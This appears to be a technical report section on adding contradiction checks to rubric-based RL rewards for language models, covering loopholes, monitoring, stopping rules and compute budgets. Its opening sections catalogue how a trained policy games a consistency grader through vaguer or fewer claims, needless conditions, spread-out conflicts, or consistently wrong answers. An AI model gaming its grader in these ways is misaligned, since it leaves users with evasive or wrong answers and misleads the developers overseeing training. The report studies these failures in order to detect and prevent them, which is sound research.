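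### Passing the check without a better answer

A policy can avoid contradictions in several ways that don't help the user. "Observed" in the table means researchers saw the behaviour in a training run with a related reward. "Predicted" means it follows from the incentives, but no published run has shown it.

| Way of passing | Example for the supplier question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer claims | "Both suppliers have strengths worth considering." | Observed |
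| Fewer claims | The answer leaves out every fact that the rubric doesn't ask for. | Observed |
| Needless conditions | "Choose A if it suits you better, and B if it doesn't." | Predicted |
| Conflicts spread across distant passages | The first paragraph recommends A, and a table at the end ranks B first. | Predicted |
| One consistent error | The answer recommends only A and misstates the delivery times to justify it. | Predicted |

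The evidence that training can make claims vaguer comes from VeriScore. The policy it trained replaced informative details with trivially true general statements, and sometimes added correct but irrelevant facts. A consistency check could cause the same problem, since a general statement conflicts with fewer claims than a specific one. Rubric items that require a particular figure or recommendation limit the damage, but broad items such as "explains the trade-offs" don't.

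A model can also earn more reward by making fewer claims. Halving the number of claims removes about three-quarters of the pairs that could conflict, so shorter answers contain fewer real contradictions and trigger fewer false alarms. Under the binary reward, the claims that training removed were mostly false, because documents had contradicted them. A consistency check can't identify which of two conflicting claims is false, so training could remove true claims just as easily.

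*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains a policy to write its own rubric before answering and bases part of its reward on whether the answer satisfies that rubric. The paper warns of a similar problem here, because the policy could write just a few trivial criteria.

Needless conditions are harder to recognise because answers often need conditions. The closest observed behaviour is the rise in "I don't know" under the binary reward, which was an improvement because the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. But attaching a condition to every recommendation would be a failure if the prompt already said that delivery time mattered most.

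A crude check would make the problem worse. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge the actions of computer-using agents and rewarded reasoning that agreed with the final verdict. Part of the method counts words such as "valid" and "incorrect" in the reasoning. A policy could satisfy a rule like that by adding the right words. A consistency check that excused any claim containing "if" would have the same weakness.

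A strong judge can probably catch a contradiction even when the two statements are far apart. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) inserted pairs of contradictory statements into stories, up to about 101,000 words apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported 119 of 120 pairs under the right category, while a weaker judge's detection rate fell from 93% in the shorter stories to 53% in the longer ones. The inserted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so a strong judge could still miss subtler conflicts. It seems more likely to miss a mismatch between a recommendation and a table, or between two figures that need arithmetic to compare, than a plain contradiction between statements several pages apart.

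A policy can resolve a contradiction by changing the claim that was right, which leaves the answer consistent but wrong. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested for a comparable problem. They asked a judge model whether a conversation broke any of 57 rules, and also asked about each rule separately. Training the judge with GRPO reduced the rate at which its overall verdict disagreed with the separate ones from 70.9% to 37.5%.

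The judge could have reached agreement by changing its verdicts on single rules, which the researchers were using as the standard. They added a penalty to discourage this, and training changed 36.4% of the overall verdicts but only 3.7% of the verdicts on single rules. They also confirmed that the judge still used all three answers (yes, no and unsure). For contradictory answers, a developer can similarly check which of the two positions the policy keeps after training.

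Rewarding consistency doesn't always reduce accuracy, even when the reward doesn't use correct answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes rewarding a model for giving similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. A judge model rated 59% of its answers correct, compared with 52% for a model trained with GRPO on word overlap with reference answers. But this reward, like other measures of agreement across answers, can't detect a contradiction within a single answer.

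### Which loophole comes first

Some of these loopholes may never matter in practice. Lyu and colleagues found a way to predict which flaw in a judge a policy will exploit first. They call the quantity exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = q \times a,$$

where $q$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show a pattern and $a$ is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited its judge, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right pattern in only six.

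Suppose a developer samples the untrained policy's answers and finds these patterns:

| Pattern | Share of answers | Share that the check passes | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between two plain sentences | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Conflict between a sentence and a table | 0.5% | 70% | 0.35% |
| Recommendation with a needless condition | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

If the rubric judge gives credit for conditional recommendations, the developer should expect needless conditions to become common before conflicts with tables do, even though the check is bad at catching those conflicts. Improving the check would do little to prevent this. A stricter rubric item, such as "recommends B without conditions", would help more.

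The prediction is only a rough guide here. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns, because the original policy almost never produced them. Their judges also answered only yes or no, whereas a rubric grader gives partial scores, so an answer that uses a pattern has to score higher than the other answers in its group. And exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to another pattern that the judge accepted more often, so developers have to keep monitoring after they find and fix the first problem.

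### Monitoring a run

A falling flag rate can mean that the policy contradicts itself less or that it writes contradictions the check misses. The developer needs measurements from outside the training grader to tell these apart.

1. Train a comparison policy from the same starting model, with the same prompts and rubric but without the consistency check.
2. Every 20 steps, sample answers from both policies to a fixed set of prompts that neither uses in training.
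3. Have a judge that plays no part in the reward look for contradictions. It should be a strong model from a different family.
4. Count the claims in each answer, the correct claims, and the share of claims that carry a condition.
5. Measure accuracy on questions with known answers and on a few general benchmarks.
6. At several points in the run, have people read a random sample of flagged answers and another of unflagged ones, without knowing which policy wrote them.

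The comparison run shows which changes the check caused. Without a similar comparison, GRPO-CARE's bonus would have seemed to raise consistency twice as much as it did. The developer should also compare the two policies at similar rubric scores, since a policy that has barely changed may contradict itself less just because it has learned less from the rubric.

The 20-step interval comes from *Rubric Dropout*, which grades each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the share of rubric items that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. For a consistency check, the equivalent is the share of answers that the training check passes and the judge not used in training flags. If that share rises, people should read those answers first.

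The choice of judge affects how much damage is visible. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge also measured a drop in quality, but a smaller one than an unrelated judge did. The judge not used in training should answer the question about contradictions in a separate call, because Liao and colleagues found that judges were usually more lenient about a rule when it was one of many than when it was the only one.

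With 1,000 independent answers from each policy, a developer could probably distinguish contradiction rates of 3% and 1.5%, but not 3% and 2%. Pooling several evaluations helps detect smaller differences if the rates are fairly stable.

Growing answer length can also distort the count of contradictions. When Wan and Chen had a judge read whole stories, the number of contradictions it reported per 10,000 words fell by about 40% as the stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, although the writing hadn't improved. The judge left out some errors in the longer texts. Wan and Chen then had it report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages fell in roughly the last 10,000 words, with the rest of the story as evidence. A developer whose policy writes long reports could check them in fixed-size windows too.

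Counting conditions doesn't show whether the user needed them. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a seven-point scale for judging this, on which an answer gets full marks only if every part is needed. Caveats included "only to sound thorough" count as padding. A judge or a human reader could apply the scale to conditional recommendations by checking whether the prompt already settles the condition.

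### When to stop

A drop in the rubric score is an unreliable warning sign by itself, because the score should fall somewhat when the check works. Suppose the policy used to write answers like X on 10% of prompts, but now recommends only one supplier on those prompts and picks the right one 60% of the time. The share of all answers that earn credit for recommending the right supplier falls by four percentage points, even though no answer has become less honest. A better measure is how often an answer recommends the right supplier and no other.

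The following readings would justify stopping. Chen, Asai and colleagues used the 10% limit for benchmarks. The other limits are suggestions that nobody has tested for this purpose.

| Measurement | Reading that justifies stopping | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | The training check flags fewer answers, but people confirm as many contradictions as before | The policy writes contradictions that the check misses |
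| Correct claims per answer | More than 10% below the comparison policy | Answers have become vaguer or leave out useful facts |
| Conditional claims | The share rises, and readers find most of the added conditions unnecessary | The policy avoids committing to an answer |
| Accuracy | Right recommendations given alone become less common than in the comparison policy, or a general benchmark falls by more than 10% | The policy has settled on wrong answers or lost other skills |
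| Flagged answers | People reject more than half of the flags | Most penalties fall on sound answers |

A drop in the total number of claims is not enough reason to stop, because under the binary reward the total fell by more than half while the number of correct claims hardly changed. The limit for flagged answers depends on the penalty. A limit of half is reasonable only if a false alarm does no more harm than a missed contradiction. A gate needs a stricter limit.

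One bad evaluation can be due to chance. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited only when its rate had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. A five-point threshold is too high for contradictions, which may affect only 1% of answers to begin with, but requiring two evaluations in a row is sensible. If people read the answers and confirm a serious problem, the developer doesn't need to wait for a second evaluation.

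After stopping, the developer can return to the last checkpoint with acceptable readings and change the grader. Adding a penalty for each new trick risks penalising the same behaviour twice. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model compares every proposed penalty with the existing list and rejects any that overlap. A penalty for needless conditions and another for indecisive answers would probably count as overlapping, since both would lower the reward for "choose A if it suits you better, and B if it doesn't."

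## What the check costs inside a training run

A consistency check grades answers throughout training, so its cost grows with the size of the run. The ProRubric experiments ran for 300 steps with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, which makes 512 answers per step and 153,600 in all. At this scale, one judge call per answer should cost a few hundred dollars and increase the run's compute by about a quarter. How long training waits for the verdicts depends mostly on scheduling.

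### A budget for 153,600 answers

The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- An answer has 2,500 tokens. Answers averaged 9,800 characters after training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and English text has about four characters per token. Answers were shorter early in training, so this overstates the total.
- The user's prompt and the judge's instructions add 1,000 tokens.
- The judge is an open model with about 30 billion parameters. Running it, one H100 (a widely rented Nvidia GPU) reads 2,500 tokens per second and writes 500.
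- An H100 costs $2.74 an hour, the mid-October transaction price in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, which would raise every cost below by 29%.

A whole-answer judge writes 500 tokens per call. The targeted check covers five credited claims per answer and writes 200 tokens on each. For pairwise comparison, a large model first extracts 30 claims, which make 435 pairs per answer and 66.8 million in the run. A small NLI model then scores each pair in both orders, using 60 tokens per comparison and processing 100,000 tokens per second. A large judge would instead read 300 tokens and write 20 for each pair.

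| Method | Judge calls or comparisons | Tokens read | Tokens written | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer judge | 153,600 | 0.54 billion | 77 million | 102 | $280 |
| Targeted check, one call per answer | 153,600 | 0.58 billion | 154 million | 149 | $410 |
| Targeted check, one call per credited claim | 768,000 | 2.7 billion | 154 million | 384 | $1,050 |
| Pairwise NLI | 133.6 million | 8.6 billion | 276 million | 236 | $650 |
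| Large judge on every pair | 66.8 million | 20.6 billion | 1.6 billion | 3,180 | $8,700 |

The NLI comparisons take only 22 of the 236 hours. Extraction takes the other 214, because a large model has to write 30 claim records for every answer. Pairwise NLI would therefore take more hours than a whole-answer judge even if the comparisons took none. The whole-answer judge processes 1.6 tokens per answer token, compared with 79 in the procedure Mündler and colleagues used in 2023.

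These figures could easily be off by a factor of two. Li, Wang and colleagues put a claim extractor inside a GRPO reward and report both token counts and step times. At the speeds assumed here, their token counts imply that the reward takes 2.3 GPU-seconds per answer, but their step times imply about 4 if all 16 of their GPUs worked on it.

Buying the judgments from a provider costs a similar amount. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, paid about $2.43 for GPT-4o to judge 500 responses against 3,766 criteria. At that rate, 153,600 answers would cost about $750, and longer answers would cost more.

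Newer chips don't necessarily reduce the cost. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, a B200 would have to do about 3.5 times as much work per hour as an H100 rented at $2.74 to be cheaper.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) timed training steps that also had 512 answers. Each step took 313 seconds with simple programmed rules as the reward. At that rate, 300 steps on the project's usual 16 GPUs would use about 417 GPU-hours. A whole-answer check would add about 25% to that total, and a separate call for each credited claim would add 92%.

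With answers of 10,000 tokens, the whole-answer check would take just over twice as long, about 230 hours, but the number of claim pairs would grow about sixteenfold if the number of claims grew in proportion to length.

### How long training has to wait

GRPO can't compute an answer's advantage until it has rewards for the whole group. In synchronous training, the update also waits for every other group in the step. If the judge starts only after the policy has written its last answer, the policy's GPUs sit idle while the judge runs.

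The timings in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* show how much scheduling matters. The paper's judge ran on separate GPUs, graded each answer against a rubric and also gave it an overall score.

| Grading | Seconds per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed rules only | 313 | |
| Judge starts after generation | 563 | 80% |
| Judge works during generation | 449 | 43% |
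| Faster judge works during generation | 337 | 8% |

The 8% delay measures only the added time. The project also needed 16 additional GPUs to run its judges, which it shared among several runs. A run that had all 16 to itself would occupy more than twice as much GPU time per step as one graded by programmed rules, even with the faster judge.

Grading during generation works because a judge can grade the short answers while the policy finishes the long ones. In the runs measured in *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), three-quarters of the answers had at most about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. The ROLL Flash training system, described in *Part II* (2025), starts grading each answer as soon as it is complete.

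In the budget above, the whole-answer check needs about 1,230 GPU-seconds per step. Eight H100s would finish in 154 seconds, as long as generation took in the 313-second step, so training would wait mainly for the verdicts on the last few answers. But reserving eight GPUs for the whole step would leave them idle about half the time and raise the rental cost from $280 to about $570. Gao and colleagues reduce this kind of waste by letting judge models share GPUs with other work.

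Sending requests in parallel also shortens the wait, but it doesn't save tokens because the same number of requests still has to be processed. VeriScore originally took about two minutes to check one response. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to less than five seconds by extracting claims from all sentences at once, verifying the claims together and running the web searches in parallel.

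A more drastic option is asynchronous training, in which the policy starts generating new answers before the grader has finished with the old ones. The update then uses answers from an earlier version of the policy. *DORA* (2026) limits how many versions behind an answer may be, because training can become unstable when the gap is too large. Gao and colleagues warn that asynchronous training often lowers accuracy. A consistency check that fits within generation time doesn't justify that risk.

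### What claim-level rewards have cost

Factuality rewards are the closest comparison that has been measured, although they must also check claims against outside sources, which a consistency check doesn't do. Li, Wang and colleagues compared their reward with FActScore and VeriScore on 50 answers, using 14-billion-parameter models for all three. Their reward replaces online searches with a checklist of verified facts and a trained truthfulness model, both prepared before the run.

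| Reward | Tokens read per answer | Tokens written per answer | Searches per answer | Seconds, in sequence | Seconds, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 55,666 | 5,702 | 52 | 198 | 10.6 |
| VeriScore | 335,910 | 3,443 | 33 | 235 | 10.9 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 1,458 | 855 | 0 | 57 | 2.0 |

Running VeriScore's requests in parallel made it more than 20 times faster but left its token use almost unchanged. Preparing material in advance reduced both time and tokens.

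In training, with 512 answers per step, generation took 35 seconds. Grading took 127 seconds with the prepared material and 1,056 with FActScore. Preparing the material took 20 hours on four H100s, and the faster grading made up that time after about 78 steps. Grading with the prepared material still took 60% of each step. In the runs that Gao and colleagues measured, a 7-billion-parameter judge took only 7%, so a claim-level reward can delay training much more than a short judge call.

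The grader has to compare an answer's claims during training, after the policy writes the answer. But before training, a strong model could list positions that would rule out each rubric item, such as recommending another supplier for the same order. ProRubric prepares its failure clauses this way, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not measure what its judge cost during training, so the size of any saving is unknown. The list would also miss conflicts that the model didn't foresee.

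The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues also relies on documents collected before training. Its judge checks the whole answer in one call instead of claim by claim, so it can grade two to four times as many answers in the same time, depending on answer length. This supports using one call per answer for a consistency check too, although a consistency check doesn't involve reading documents.

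### Reducing the number of comparisons

Comparing only claims about the same subject would reduce 435 pairs to 75 if the 30 claims were evenly divided among five subjects. This saves only about 18 H100-hours with an NLI model, because extraction uses most of the compute, but about 2,460 H100-hours with a large judge. Either way, the grader misses conflicts between claims that the extractor files under different subjects.

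An NLI filter can also reduce the number of pairs a judge reads. In the database test described earlier, Nakashima and colleagues tried four ways of choosing which Japanese records to compare. With all four, the filter cut the judge's token use to between 64.1% and 68.5% of the original, and recall fell by at most five percentage points.

The token count leaves out the NLI model's computation, and contradictions were far more common in the database than in a policy's answers. The result is evidence that a filter can save tokens, but not of how much it would save in a training grader.

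A filter can increase the total compute. Suppose it selects the answers that a whole-answer judge reads, and wrongly flags one in a thousand consistent pairs of claims. With 435 pairs per answer and independent errors, it would send about 35% of consistent answers to the judge. Extraction, filtering and judging would together take about 272 H100-hours, compared with 102 for judging every answer. Using a program to split the answers into sentences instead would reduce the total to about 58 hours, but more claims would be separated from their conditions. A filter makes most sense when the grader already extracts claims for another part of the reward.

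### Using a small trained judge

Small models can grade ordinary rubric items surprisingly well. Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activations of Qwen3-1.7B, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. The probe predicts GPT-4o's verdict on one criterion at a time. They trained it on the 500 responses that GPT-4o had judged, then used it as the reward in GRPO.

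| Training judge | Total judging time | Elapsed training time | Policy's final rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 2.3 hours | 8.9 hours | 0.643 |
| 8-billion-parameter model that writes its verdicts | 25.0 hours | 11.2 hours | 0.594 |

Judging took less than a tenth as long with the probe, but the whole run was only about a fifth shorter, because many judge calls already ran in parallel and the rest of the training took as long as before.

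Larger probes agreed slightly better with GPT-4o on fixed answers but trained worse policies. The policy trained with the probe on an 8-billion-parameter model scored only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger probes gave too many answers extreme scores, leaving GRPO with less variation to learn from. A developer should therefore test a small judge in a short training run as well as on labelled answers.

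These results may not carry over to contradictions. If 1% of ordinary answers contained a contradiction, a training set of 500 would include only about five examples. The probe's agreement with GPT-4o also fell when other models wrote the answers, from 0.835 to 0.741 macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria). A policy's writing changes during training, which could lower agreement in the same way.

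*VeriFastScore* (2025) reports training a model to score a response's factuality directly, without listing and verifying claims, and abandoning it because the scores correlated poorly with the correct ones. Giving a single consistency verdict on a whole answer resembles that task. Asking whether the answer contradicts one credited claim is closer to what the successful probe did, so the targeted check seems the better place to try a small judge. The matched pairs described earlier could provide enough contradictory examples to train it.

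### Checking only some answers

The grader could run the consistency check only on answers that would otherwise score at or above their group's average, since training already discourages the rest. In the model that *OPD Before RL* examined, though, all eight answers received full marks in 41% of groups, so every answer in those groups would be at the average and need checking. If half the answers in the other groups also qualified, the grader would still check about 71% of all answers.

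Penalising top answers lowers the group average. An unchecked contradictory answer that was slightly below the old average may then be above the new one, so the grader has to recompute the average and check any answer that has moved above it. The check also adds delay because it can't start until the rubric scores are ready. Weaker answers aren't checked, so false alarms can penalise only answers that were scoring well.

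Checking a random share avoids these selection problems. Let $u$ be the share of answers checked, $R$ the recall and $d$ the deduction the grader would use if it checked everything. If the grader divides the deduction by $u$, a contradictory answer loses on average

$$u \cdot R \cdot \frac{d}{u} = R\,d,$$

which is the same as under full checking. The average deterrent is unchanged, but the variance of the penalty becomes

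$$d^2 R\left(\frac{1}{u} - R\right).$$

With $d = 0.25$ and $R = 0.8$, the standard deviation is 0.10 if the grader checks every answer and 0.40 if it checks a quarter of them. When it checks a quarter, three-quarters of contradictory answers keep their full reward, while most of the checked ones lose a whole point. False alarms also take reward from fewer sound answers, but each of those answers loses four times as much.

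Rubric rewards are already noisy. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* describes a test in which a model-based grader scored the same answers ten times. An answer's advantage changed sign 18.6% of the time, so the same answer could be reinforced in one grading and discouraged in another. The test used prompts on which answers differed in their compliance with explicit constraints, so the rate may differ on other prompts.

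A larger penalty also doesn't make up for checking fewer answers in groups that are otherwise tied at full marks if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the division cancels out the size of the penalty. Checking a quarter of the answers would then cut the average deterrent in those groups to about a quarter. Random checking works better with versions of GRPO that only subtract the group average, but a reward that can't go below zero still limits how large the penalty can be. If the grader checks a quarter of the answers, a deduction of 0.25 has to be multiplied by four, which already takes away the full reward.

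If the grader checks only a random sample, it is better to sample whole groups of answers to the same prompt than single answers. Otherwise, two equally contradictory answers in a group can receive very different rewards because the grader checked only one. Sampling whole groups makes the comparisons within each group fair, but it doesn't remove the noise across prompts.

### Reusing the rubric judge's call

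If the rubric judge already reads the whole answer in one call, the grader can add the question about contradictions to that call. If this adds 200 tokens of instructions and 200 of output, the extra work takes about 20 H100-hours, or $56, compared with 102 H100-hours for a separate call.

Adding the check to the rubric judge's call risks lowering recall, because Liao and colleagues found that judges are more lenient when they apply many rules at once. If the judge flags 5% of answers, rechecking them in a separate call adds about 5 hours, for a total of roughly $70. Adding the check to the rubric call saves nothing if the judge grades each rubric item in a separate call, because no single call covers the whole rubric.

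A grader can also skip reasoning on less important criteria. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, the judge reasoned before grading important criteria but not those with a weight of 1 or 2. Early trials showed no noticeable loss of reward quality. A targeted check could similarly reason only about the claims that earn the most points.

### Choosing a method

Whether to penalize contradictions or only monitor them depends partly on how common they are. If the check catches 75% of contradictory answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 27% of its flags are correct when 0.5% of answers are contradictory, and about 70% are correct when 3% are. Below about 0.5%, the compute is better used for monitoring than for penalties.

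The table gives the extra computing as a share of the 417 GPU-hours in the example. The limits it lists are suggestions based on the estimates above, and no published run has tested them. The shares are rougher for long reports, because generating longer answers would also make the rest of the run use more computing.

| Answer length | Contradiction rate before training | Extra computing available | Method |
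|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Below 0.5% | About 2% | No penalty; check 1,000 sampled answers every 20 steps |
| A few paragraphs | 0.5% or more | Under 10% | Add the question to the rubric judge's call, then recheck flagged answers |
| A few paragraphs | 0.5% or more | About 40% | Targeted check of all credited claims in one call, then recheck flagged answers |
| One to three pages | 0.5% to 3% | Under 10% | Whole-answer judge on a random quarter of groups, without dividing by the standard deviation |
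| One to three pages | 0.5% to 3% | About 30% | Whole-answer judge on every answer, then recheck flagged answers |
| One to three pages | Above 3% | About 65% | Whole-answer judge and targeted check, then recheck flagged answers |
| A long report | 0.5% or more | Under 10% | Whole-answer judge on a random tenth of groups, for monitoring only |
| A long report | 0.5% or more | More than 100% | Small trained extractor, NLI filter on claims about the same subject, then a judge that reads each pair in context |
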